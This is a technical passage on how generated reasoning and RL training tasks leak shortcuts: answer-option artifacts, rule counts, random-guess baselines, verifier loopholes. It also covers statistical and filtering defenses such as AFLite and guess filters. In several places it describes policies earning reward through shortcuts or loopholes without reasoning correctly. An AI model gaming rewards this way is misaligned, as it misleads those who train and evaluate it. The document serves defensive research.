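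RAVEN's generator makes each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct panel. Suppose the correct panel is a large black triangle. Three of the wrong options might have a different shape, two a different size and two a different colour. "Triangle" then appears in five of the eight options, "large" in six and "black" in six. A solver that takes the most common value of each attribute picks the large black triangle without using the grid. Neural networks trained on only the options scored far above the 12.5% chance level.

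I-RAVEN, a repaired version of RAVEN, builds the options from the correct panel. It copies that panel with, say, a different shape, then copies both panels with a different size, then copies all four with a different colour. The eight options are every combination of two shapes, two sizes and two colours. Each value appears in exactly four options, so the vote is always tied and the solver can only guess.

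Shuffling the options in the original dataset would not have helped, because this vote doesn't depend on their order.

### Counts that predict the answer

The artifacts in JustLogic and RAVEN came from choices that the programmers could have made differently. A clue can also follow from the task itself. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports several such clues in SimpleLogic, a set of generated logic problems.

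A SimpleLogic problem has some facts ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("if smart and cautious, then sad") and a query ("Alice is sad"). The task is to decide whether the facts and rules prove the query. A problem has between 5 and 30 adjectives, at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and needs at most six steps of reasoning. One generator, Rule-Priority, draws the number of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and then computes the label.

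Adding a rule can make new proofs possible and never invalidates existing ones, so queries are more likely to be provable in problems with more rules. Among Rule-Priority problems with 38 rules, 49.9% of queries are provable, so the rule count doesn't help a solver guess the answer. Among those with 80 rules, 92.7% are provable, so a solver can usually be right by counting the rules and answering "true".

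The number of facts works the same way, since facts also only help. Long rules have the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues capture this with a statistic that they call the branching factor,

$$b = \frac{\text{number of facts} + \text{total conditions in all rules}}{\text{number of facts} + \text{number of rules}},$$

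and a higher value makes a query less likely to be provable.

These counts predict the label better together than separately. When there are 15 facts, 90.8% of queries are provable. If $b$ is also between 2.65 and 2.75, the share rises to 97.5%, and if there are also 58 rules, it reaches 99.1%. These examples are a small part of the data, but a solver can label almost all of them correctly without applying any rules.

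The correlation between rule count and label changes with the generator, so the count is a shortcut rather than an easy but valid way to find the answer. Zhang and colleagues show this with BERT, a pretrained language model. After training on Rule-Priority problems, BERT scored at least 95.5% at every reasoning depth on held-out problems from the same generator. It scored only 57.3% on six-step problems from a second generator, Label-Priority, which first sets what is provable and then generates rules to fit. A BERT trained on Label-Priority problems scored 53.0% on two-step Rule-Priority problems.

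Both generators can produce every problem in the space, and both follow the same rules of logic. Zhang and colleagues also showed that BERT is large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solves every problem of up to ten steps.

Training on both generators together gave near-perfect scores on held-out problems from the mixture. But when Zhang and colleagues changed Label-Priority slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%.

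To test the effect of the rule count, they made a balanced set in which about half of the queries at each rule count up to 80 are provable. The original BERT scored 95.5% on six-step problems from the ordinary Rule-Priority data but 88.3% on those from the balanced set, so it had been relying partly on the rule count. A new BERT trained on balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step Label-Priority problems, up from 57.3%, so the rule count explains some of the failure but not most of it.

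Balancing by discarding examples is expensive. If a share $p$ of the examples in some group is provable, and $p$ is above one half, the developer has to generate

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many examples to end up with a group of the original size in which half are provable. For $p = 0.975$ that is 20 times as many, and for $p = 0.991$ it is about 56. Balancing the rule count up to 80 took ten times the original data and 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Zhang and colleagues estimate that going up to 110 rules would take more than 100 times the data. Balancing several counts at once costs still more, because together they leave even fewer examples with the rarer label.

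### Random formulas that a guess can satisfy

Computer scientists ran into a similar issue with the satisfiability problem long before language models. A formula consists of clauses, and each clause is a list of literals, which are variables or their negations. An assignment makes each variable true or false. It satisfies a clause if at least one literal in it is true, and it satisfies the formula if it satisfies every clause. The problem is to determine whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, and no known algorithm does this quickly for all formulas.

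In 1979, Allen Goldberg analysed randomly generated formulas and found that a standard search procedure solves them quickly on average. This made satisfiability look easier than its reputation suggested. In 1983, John Franco and Marvin Paull showed that the result was due to the formulas being so easy to satisfy that trying a few random assignments would usually be enough, without any search.

Clause length explains much of this. A random assignment fails a clause only if every literal in it comes out false, which for $k$ literals has probability $2^{-k}$. It therefore satisfies a formula of $m$ independently drawn clauses with probability

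$$\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right)^m.$$

A random assignment satisfies 50 random clauses of ten literals each with probability $(1 - 1/1024)^{50}$, or about 95%. With three literals per clause, the probability is $(7/8)^{50}$, or about 0.1%. If a task asked for a satisfying assignment, a random guesser would get nearly full marks with ten-literal clauses and almost nothing with three-literal clauses. The two prompts would look much alike, and the verifier would be correct on both.

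Formulas with short clauses can still be easy, however. In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque measured how long a search procedure took on random formulas with three literals per clause. The hardest had about 4.3 clauses per variable, and about half of those were satisfiable. The satisfiable share falls from almost all formulas well below that ratio to almost none well above it.

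If a task requires only a yes-or-no answer on whether a formula is satisfiable, and its generator draws the numbers of clauses and variables independently, many formulas will be far from the hard region. A solver can then usually answer correctly from the ratio of clauses to variables alone. This ratio is a shortcut like the rule count in SimpleLogic, except that a higher ratio makes "yes" less likely rather than more likely.

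### Blind search on the ARC puzzles

People design the ARC puzzles by hand, so the puzzles aren't generated in the sense used so far. They are still useful here because the organisers measured how well simple baseline solvers did and changed later versions in response. In ARC-AGI-1, the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how each input grid turns into its output grid and apply the same change to a new input.

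Icecuber, the program that won a 2020 competition, used brute force. According to *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), it applies simple functions to pieces of the input grid and keeps combining them until some combination reproduces the example outputs. The runner-up had 50 hand-written grid operations and searched for useful sequences of them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects candidates. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which describes the runner-up's method, also quotes Icecuber's developer as saying, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

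The best entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private puzzles. But *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of them were solved by at least one entry, mostly with variations of brute-force search. The paper suggests that nearly half of the puzzles might be open to such methods.

Pooling solvers like this only makes sense because an ARC answer is a whole grid, which a solver is very unlikely to get right by luck. On questions with four options, at least one of ten random guessers would be right about 94% of the time, so the pooled figure would not be evidence of shortcuts.

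For the next version, the organisers filtered the evaluation sets to remove every puzzle that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* changelog. Chollet and colleagues also designed new puzzles to resist search, for example by combining several rules that interact. In results from May 2025, Icecuber scored 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

This drop doesn't show that the filter removed the puzzles that were especially easy to search, because the new puzzles were harder for every solver listed at the time. Other solvers' scores fell just as far. OpenAI's o3 went from 53.0% to 3.0% on the same two tests, a larger drop in proportion. Chollet and colleagues also say that scores below 5% are mostly noise.

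### Screening games with random play

ARC-AGI-3 replaced ARC's static puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid, gets no instructions and has to discover the controls and the goal. The simple baseline solver here is an agent that presses buttons without understanding the game.

Such agents did well in a preview of three public games in the summer of 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists the top entries in a 30-day contest, which were tested on three more games that were kept private. The four entries labeled "Smart Random" completed 18, 13, 12 and 11 levels, while the best entries that used a language model completed five. The winner was a small network that learned which actions change the screen. In one public game, it made almost 350 moves, clicking with no result, before it found what it could click. ARC Prize concluded that some of the games could be brute-forced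 without reasoning.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an automated screen added for the full benchmark. A random player first takes up to 50,000 steps in each game to check that nobody can win a level by accident. In a second run of 1,000,000 steps, the random player must not beat any level after the first.

The developers also map each level as a graph, with each distinct game state as a node and each action as a link to the next state. From this graph they can calculate the probability that random play wins, or bound it when the graph is too large to finish. They accept a level if a random player wins no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Opening levels can be easier because they serve as tutorials. In the game `ls20`, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

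The graph is useful because a million steps of random play can fail to reveal that a level is too easy. If each attempt lasts 100 steps, a million-step run contains 10,000 attempts. A level that random play wins once in 10,000 attempts on average would still go unbeaten in about 37% of such runs.

A bigger limitation is that the screen uses plain random play, while the agents that did well in the preview learned as they went. For example, a level might require clicking three cells in the right order on a grid where only five cells respond to clicks. A random player has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting a given cell, so its chance of making three correct clicks in a row is about 1 in 69 billion. An agent that has learned which five cells respond and picks among them at random has a 1 in 125 chance. The level would easily pass the screen even though the kind of agent that won the preview could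 solve it.

The benchmark's scoring partly protects against solvers that finish a level by using many more actions than a person would. A level's score is the ratio of the human action count to the agent's, squared, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%. A training environment that rewarded only finishing the level would not have this protection.

### What audits of training collections have checked

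The datasets described so far are mostly used to test models. The best-known collections of generators for RLVR seem to have had less of this scrutiny. There appears to be no well-known audit that runs simple baseline solvers across Reasoning Gym, RLVE, or the puzzle collections SynLogic and Enigmata, though a lesser-known one may exist. For example, the lookup in `acre` would take minutes to run, but there seems to be no published figure for how often it works.

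Some developers screen their generators in other ways. He and colleagues had a language model write eight generators for each of around 100 keywords, and kept 418 of them. Besides using the language-model judge that looks for loopholes, they had a language model solve problems at five difficulty levels and kept a generator only if accuracy fell significantly as difficulty rose.

This test catches a shortcut that works equally well at every level and makes the whole task trivial, but not one that works less often as the problems grow. In the grid-path task, the greedy rule probably succeeds less often on larger grids because there are more places to go wrong. A model that used only the greedy rule would still show the expected decline, and the generator would pass the test.

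Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), who had built 50 generators of their own, report the closest thing to an outside audit in *Reasoning Core*. They had language models review the source code, prompts, answers and scorers, and people made the final decision on each suspected fault. They also had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer sample problems at the two easiest settings without written reasoning, and investigated every case where it didn't get full reward. When they applied this procedure to other people's collections, they confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators.

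Sileo and colleagues highlight examples of scoring and generation errors, not shortcuts. One Reasoning Gym scorer gives full marks to any non-empty answer, which is a verifier loophole. One SynLogic generator can print constraints that contradict its own stored solution, so a model that reasons correctly gets no reward. Sileo and colleagues caution that the counts can't be used to rank the collections, because they had been correcting their own tasks throughout development.

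The sampling part of this audit is badly suited to finding shortcuts because it flags only failures for investigation. A task with a good shortcut produces correct answers and full reward, so it isn't flagged. The code reviewer could still notice a shortcut, but only if they thought to look for one. Developers could improve the sampling by also running the same model, still without written reasoning, at much higher difficulty settings and investigating the tasks where it keeps succeeding.

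## When does a solver's success count as evidence of a shortcut?

One correct answer to a yes-or-no question is almost no evidence of a shortcut, because a coin flip would be right half the time. If a solver answers 7,000 of 10,000 fresh questions correctly, some of the questions almost certainly contain clues to their answers, but the total doesn't show which ones. A solver that found a clue in 4,000 questions and guessed on the other 6,000 would get about 7,000 right, about 3,000 of them by luck. Such a result can therefore justify fixing the generator without justifying discarding any particular question.

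### Correcting for chance

The same arithmetic gives a score that allows for guessing. Suppose a solver knows the answer to a share $s$ of the instances and is right at the chance level $c$ on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = s + (1-s)c$, and solving for $s$ gives the chance-corrected score:

$$s = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect solver. The overlap rule that Chen and colleagues ran on JustLogic has $a = 71.8\%$ and $c = 35.0\%$, so its score is about 0.57. The correction makes scores comparable across tasks. For example, an accuracy of 60% gives 0.2 on a balanced yes-or-no task, but almost 0.6 on a task with 100 equally likely answers.

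The choice of $c$ can change the score a lot. If nine in ten answers to a yes-or-no task are "yes", a solver with 92% accuracy scores 0.84 against a coin flip but only 0.2 against always answering "yes". The safe choice for $c$ is the higher of these two baselines. Scores well below zero are also worth checking, because a yes-or-no rule that is right 10% of the time becomes 90% accurate when reversed.

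Real solvers don't split neatly into knowing and guessing, so $s$ is only a rough estimate of how many instances contain a clue.

### How many instances, and how many rules

An accuracy measured on a sample needs a confidence interval. Chen and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy $a$ on $n$ instances runs between

$$\frac{a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

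with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For the overlap rule on 1,050 questions, this gives 69.0% to 74.4%, nowhere near chance. Small samples are much less informative. Four of the 18 people in the JustLogic study got all seven of their questions right, and the interval for such a perfect score is 64.6% to 100%.

A generator can produce more instances, so there is little reason to test a solver on a small sample. On a yes-or-no task, the 95% confidence interval around chance accuracy (50%) is roughly ±10 points with 100 instances and ±1 point with 10,000.

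The interval assumes that the developer picked the rule in advance. If they try ten useless rules on 100 yes-or-no instances and keep the best, its expected accuracy is 57.5%, as Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate. They propose comparing the best of $t$ attempts with the best of $t$ random guessers. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ answers right, the probability that at least one of the $t$ guessers gets $k$ or more right is

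$$1 - F(k-1)^t.$$

More instances also help here. With 1,000 instances, it would take more than 10,000 useless rules for the best one's expected accuracy to reach 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno tested this on language-model prompts, where picking the best of many attempts poses the same problem. They ran six small models on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt, and recorded the best score each time. Of 288 best scores, 255 beat ordinary chance, but 56 of those did not beat the score expected from the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts.

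Another option is to require stronger evidence for each rule. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of rules, so with 20 rules a 5% level becomes 0.25%. Holm's version, which Chen and colleagues use when comparing models, is a little less strict. It divides by the full number of rules only for the smallest p-value, by one less for the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first rule that fails.

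The simplest remedy is to choose the best rule on one batch and then score only that rule on instances generated from new seeds. Fitting a classifier needs the same precaution, because it amounts to trying a very large number of rules.

### Flags on single instances

Now suppose a developer runs several solvers and flags every instance that at least one of them gets right. If $m$ solvers guess independently, they flag an instance with probability

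$$1 - (1-c)^m.$$

If one correct answer is enough to flag a question, five solvers that flip coins would flag about 97% of yes-or-no questions. Eight random guesses would flag about 90% of questions with four options, but only about 8% of questions with 100 equally likely answers. Real solvers aren't independent, which can push the rate higher. For example, a solver that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" will together flag every yes-or-no question.

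Even a single good solver flags some questions only because it guessed correctly. Under the knows-or-guesses assumption, the share of its correct answers that come from a clue is $s/a$, its corrected score divided by its accuracy, which is about 79% for the overlap rule. A solver with 40% accuracy on the same questions would have a corrected score of only 0.08, so about four in five of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

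A developer can check whether a success was luck by regenerating the instance with new parameters and running the rule again. For example, suppose a greedy rule finds the route with the lowest total across a four-by-four grid of numbers. The developer can keep the grid size, redraw the numbers 20 times and count the successes. One success would suggest that the original was a fluke, while 18 would suggest that the rule works on most grids of that kind. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten redraws, so out of a thousand instances first solved by luck, only about one should pass all ten.

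The result of a redraw depends on what the developer keeps fixed. In `acre`, the detector task, a lookup works when the test case repeats one of the observations. If the developer redraws everything, the success rate shows how common such repeats are. If they keep the repeat and redraw only the colours and shapes, the lookup should work every time, which confirms that the repeat is the clue.

Fresh seeds can rule out luck, but they can't distinguish a shortcut from a correct method, because both keep working. To tell them apart, the developer has to change how the program generates instances. Zhang and colleagues did this to check the rule-count shortcut in their logic problems, sampling uniformly from the whole problem space as well as using their two generators. The count predicted the label under all three sampling methods, but to different degrees, so a cut-off fitted to one would misclassify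 problems from another.

Changing only how a problem is presented can also help test for a shortcut. Chen and colleagues shuffled the premises, which can't affect the answer but would break a rule based on their position. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 2.8 points and Llama3-8B's fell by 3.3, so neither model seems to have depended much on the order.

### Is every predictive feature an artifact?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give the strictest answer. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should predict the label. With two equally common labels, a competency problem is one where

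$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a particular word. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how often reviewers use it in each way, and hasn't learned to understand the sentence.

They also explain how such correlations arise. Imagine someone who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but throws away a share $r$ of those where the feature appears with the label "no". Among the remaining examples with the feature, the share labelled "yes" is

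$$\frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

Gardner and colleagues meant this as a simplified model of human bias, but a program can do it literally. Suppose a puzzle generator produces equal numbers of large grids with the answers "yes" and "no", but discards any puzzle that takes too long to check. If this removes half of the large "no" grids and none of the large "yes" grids, two thirds of the remaining large grids have the answer "yes".

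A test for correlations between single words and labels in SNLI, a dataset of premises and hypotheses, covered all 28,000 words in the vocabulary and used a Bonferroni correction. By this test, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36% is enough, compared with 33.3% by chance. The words "for" and "to" were the strongest evidence for the "neutral" label. With a million generated instances, even smaller correlations will be significant, so a developer also needs the chance-corrected score to judge whether a correlation is large enough to matter.

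Small correlations may still be harmful. Gardner and colleagues trained a model on SNLI, then tested it on single words. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 points more probability when the word had a strong statistical link to that label than when the link was weak. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats those words in a sentence.

The main objection to this definition is that it counts nearly everything as a shortcut. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example of a tiny grammar for restaurant reviews, such as "the pizza was delicious". For no phrase to predict the sentiment, pizza and sushi must get equally good reviews, and exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones must use a negation. Real reviews won't meet these conditions, and a larger grammar adds more.

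Eisenstein prefers to ask whether changing a feature changes the label. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A correlation is worrying when a feature predicts the label but can be changed without affecting it. The islanders' names in a generated logic puzzle would be an obvious candidate for such a feature.

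Some features fall between these cases. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The first is how likely the label is to change if the feature changes, and the second is how likely adding the feature is to produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a good model should use it together with the rest of the sentence. The rule count in Zhang and colleagues' problems is a bit like "not" because it affects the answer without determining it.

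In algorithmic tasks, a correct method can also use only a single feature. For example, the last digit determines whether a number is even. In Zhang and colleagues' problems, a query that appears among the given facts is provable by definition, so a solver that answers "true" in that case is correct. Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to language, and even there they concede that one strong correlation is just a fact about English, since a phrase beginning with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have".

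The number of features a solver uses doesn't settle whether its success is evidence of a shortcut. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that pairs of words can mislead a model, just as single words can. But in the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, neither input alone predicts the output, while the two together determine it completely. If pairs counted as artifacts too, removing them would leave nothing to learn.

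For generated tasks, the most workable criterion is whether the rule still works when the generator changes but the task doesn't. The last-digit rule does, while a cut-off on the rule count doesn't. Applying this criterion requires judgement about which changes are fair, and Eisenstein argues that no useful definition can avoid that kind of domain knowledge.

### Measuring the clue in one instance

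Right-or-wrong scoring gives a lucky guess and a confident correct answer the same score. A solver that outputs probabilities allows a finer measure. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) develops one from the idea of usable information. Encrypting a sentence doesn't remove the information about its meaning, but it stops an ordinary classifier from using that information. How much information is usable therefore depends on the family of solvers, $\mathcal{V}$.

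To measure it, a developer fits one model from the family on the inputs and another on blank inputs, which can only learn how common each answer is. For an instance with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, the pointwise usable information is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ comes from the model with inputs and $p(y)$ from the model without them. With three equally common labels, $p(y)$ is 1/3. If the model with inputs gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1.43 bits. At 0.5 it is 0.58 bits, at 1/3 it is zero, and at 0.1 it is −1.74 bits, which means that the input misled the model. The average over many held-out instances estimates the usable information in the dataset.

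To locate a clue, the developer can refit the model on part of the input. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this on SNLI with BERT:

| Input | Entailment (bits) | Neutral (bits) | Contradiction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Same words, shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Words in both sentences | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 |
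| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

The hypothesis alone provides about half of the information that BERT gets from both sentences, and word order adds very little.

Clues can overlap, so subtracting one row from another can be misleading. To measure what clue $X$ adds to clue $B$, one can fit one model on $B$ alone and another on $B$ and $X$ together, then take the difference between their scores. In a hate-speech dataset, 50 offensive words provided 0.490 bits about the label, and 0.482 bits beyond what the post's sentiment provided, so almost none of their predictive power came from sentiment. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses these quantities to build unit tests for datasets.

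A high PVI on a single example can be luck. A badly fitted solver that put 90% on a random label would score 1.43 bits whenever it was right, and only its poor average would reveal the problem. On SNLI, the values were fairly stable across training runs with different seeds, with correlations above 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical judgements with less usable information, so the measure is noisier when the clues are weaker. It also suits tasks with a few fixed answers better than tasks like Sudoku, and Ethayarajh and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work.

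### When every solver fails

A failed baseline can be good evidence that one particular rule doesn't work. If a rule gets 50.0% on 10,000 balanced yes-or-no instances, its true accuracy is probably within one percentage point of chance. But Feng and colleagues compare each baseline to a hypothesis test for one specific pattern, and a failure leaves every other pattern untested.

An extreme dataset built from SNLI contains three copies of each example. Each copy has a different label, and its premise is replaced with that label, such as the single word "Entailment". A hypothesis-only solver is given the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't beat chance. A solver that uses the premise gets every example right.

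Testing each half of the input separately doesn't solve the problem, as their code-word version of SNLI shows. Its most extreme form consists of the nine possible pairs of premise and hypothesis code words, and each code word appears once with each label. One word alone therefore gives no information about the label, although the pair determines it completely (1.58 bits). The dataset also satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition, adapted to three labels, even though a nine-line lookup table solves it.

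SWAG is a dataset that asks for the most plausible continuation of a description. Its wrong options were chosen to make a group of partial-input and heuristic classifiers fail. Schwartz and Stanovsky report that early models scored about 59%. BERT then reached 86% using the full input. Feng and colleagues conclude that building a dataset this way may only make it hard enough to defeat the baselines used in its construction. Reading examples one by one is unlikely to reveal the remaining artifacts, because they are visible only across many examples.

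A rule can also score near chance on average but work perfectly on a few instances. If a rule is always right on 2% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 51%. In a run of 16,000 training prompts, 320 would contain a reliable clue. Scoring the rule separately for each difficulty level, template and answer gives the developer a better chance of finding these prompts.

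## What should be done with the instances a cheap solver gets right?

A developer who finds a shortcut can filter out the instances it solves, give them less weight, or repair the generator so that the shortcut stops working. For generated tasks, repair is usually the best option because new instances take almost no effort to generate. Filtering takes less work than repair, but it can replace one shortcut with another.

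Suppose a task asks for the fewest coins that add up to a target between 1 and 20, when the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4. A greedy solver keeps taking the largest coin that fits. It correctly takes 4 and 3 for a target of 7, but for 6 it takes 4, 1 and 1, although 3 and 3 would be enough. It is right on 16 of the 20 targets and wrong on 6, 10, 14 and 18. These four targets are the greedy rule's conflict set, the instances where the shortcut's answer differs from the correct one.

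Deleting the 16 targets that the greedy solver gets right leaves a different shortcut. On each of the other four, the solver uses exactly one coin too many, so "the greedy answer minus one" is always right. A policy could earn full reward with this rule without ever comparing two ways of making the total, but it would be wrong on all 16 deleted targets.

An equal mix of conflicts and other targets works better, since each of these two rules is then right only half the time. But every target that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 is a conflict, except 2 itself. A solver that subtracts one from the greedy answer whenever the remainder is 2 is wrong only on the target 2, so it gets about 97% of the equal mix right. It gives the same answers as dividing the target by 4 and rounding up. To keep this rule from working, the developer has to change the coins as well.

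### AFLite, step by step

The best-known filtering algorithm is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering). *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of commonsense problems, introduced it as a version of the method used to build SWAG that needs less compute. SWAG's method retrained a model in every round and needed a surplus of generated options to choose from. AFLite runs a large model over the data once and then fits only small classifiers.

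Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more thoroughly. On SNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses, it works like this:

1. Train a language model on a random 10% of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a vector.
2. Split the remaining examples at random. Fit a linear classifier on 50,000 of them and predict the labels of the rest. Do this 64 times with different splits.
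3. Give each example $i$ a predictability score, counting only the rounds in which the classifier did not train on it:

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i}{\text{all predictions for } i}.$$

4. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller dataset. Stop when fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75, or when the dataset reaches a chosen minimum size.

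Ideally, the algorithm would find the subset on which the classifiers do worst, but there are far too many subsets to try, so it approximates that subset by removing the most predictable examples in batches.

Refitting the classifiers after each slice is removed leaves a harder set of examples. RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 62.6% on the examples left after this repeated filtering. It scored 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of examples in a single pass with one model.

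Refitting would probably also avoid the "minus one" problem in the coin task. If the classifiers predict how far the correct answer is from the greedy one, they would first learn "no difference", and AFLite would remove targets that the greedy solver gets right. Once conflicts were in the majority, the refitted classifiers would learn "one less", and AFLite would start removing conflicts, so the data would end up near an equal mix. If the classifiers could also use the remainder, they would predict almost everything, and AFLite would keep deleting until it reached the minimum size.

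### What AFLite achieved

Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data with a known artifact. The two classes formed concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, but 75% of the points also had extra features that revealed their class. On the version with the widest gap between the circles, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance level. A classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. So the filter removed most of the artifact and left the real task mostly intact.

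Filtering reduced SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. The accuracies below are for test data filtered in the same way, except in the middle column, where the training set is 92,000 examples chosen at random.

| | Original (%) | Random subset (%) | Filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

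The random subset shows that having less data explains little of RoBERTa's drop. The table shows that the filtered examples are harder for RoBERTa, but it doesn't show that a model learns better reasoning from them.

A better test is how a model trained on filtered data does on a different test set. In HANS, the hypotheses reuse the premise's words, which can lead models to answer "entailment". Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 SNLI examples and tested it on only the HANS cases where that answer is wrong. Compared with training on all of SNLI, accuracy on the three types of case rose from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8%.

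Some of that gain may come from a change in the balance of labels. The filtered data has many more neutral examples than contradictions, and a model that answers "neutral" more often will do better on a test where "entailment" is always wrong. The filtered data made little difference on several other language tests, and it lowered accuracy on one from 72.6% to 69.9%.

The results on photographs were less encouraging. On a set of unusually hard images, an image classifier scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% of it, and 8.5% after training on a random 40%. Filtering therefore worked better than random selection, but worse than using all the data.

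### The guess filter in Kimi k1.5

The Kimi Team (2025) used a simpler filter for reinforcement learning in *Kimi k1.5*. They were concerned that some hard problems have answers that are easy to guess, so a model can earn reward with faulty reasoning. They first excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. They then asked a model to guess the answers to the remaining general questions without writing any reasoning, and dropped each prompt it got right within $N$ attempts. They report that $N = 8$ removes most "easy-to-hack" prompts.

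But some guesses will be right by luck. The filter drops about a third of prompts even when each guess independently has only a 5% chance of being right. It therefore suits problems with many possible answers. In the coin task, the answer is always between 1 and 5, so even uniformly random guesses would remove about 83% of the prompts, including the conflicts.

The developer could ask for a list of the coins instead of how many there are. This would make guessing much harder, but the greedy solver would still be right on the same 16 targets. The guess filter can also miss a shortcut that requires written steps. For a target of 987, a model may fail to guess the greedy answer because it needs several lines to work it out, but it could write those lines during training.

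*Kimi k1.5* estimates difficulty separately, by having a model answer each prompt ten times and recording how often it is right. It would be useful to compare this rate with how often the model is right when guessing. If a model is right 90% of the time with reasoning and 5% of the time when guessing, its correct answers probably come from reasoning, even though the eight-guess filter would drop the prompt a third of the time.

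Two systems from 2026 filter for difficulty instead. Zeng and colleagues use dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose responses all earn the same reward. This saves computation but doesn't test for shortcuts. If the policy uses the greedy rule in half of its responses and solves the problem properly in the rest, dynamic sampling would usually keep the conflicts and drop the other targets, because the two methods earn different rewards only on the conflicts. If the policy always uses the greedy rule, dynamic sampling drops every target, because each target's responses are all right or all wrong.

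In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filter puzzles before training. They generate random boards for Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and use an exact solver to keep those whose shortest solution length is in a chosen range. Each remaining board requires a certain number of moves, but a greedy player might still find them.

### Reweighting with the solver's probability

Reweighting keeps every instance but changes how much each one matters. If $b(x)$ is the probability that the baseline solver gives to the right answer on instance $x$, the simplest weight is

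$$w(x) = 1 - b(x).$$

The greedy coin solver assigns probability 1 to a single answer, so $b(x)$ is 1 on the 16 targets it gets right and 0 on the conflicts. These weights would remove the 16 targets, just as the filter does. To avoid this, the solver's probabilities need to reflect how often it is right.

Suppose the solver instead gives 80% to the greedy answer and 20% to the greedy answer minus one. The 16 targets now have a weight of 0.2 each and the four conflicts 0.8 each, so both groups have a total weight of 3.2. This produces the equal mix without the developer choosing the proportions by hand. As long as the solver gives all its remaining probability to the right answer on the conflicts, the totals are equal for any accuracy $a$, because they are proportional to $a(1-a)$ and $(1-a)a$.

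Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, compared this weighting with a method called a product of experts. They first train a solver that can only use the shortcut and then freeze it. While the main model trains, they multiply its probability for each answer by the solver's and rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b),$$

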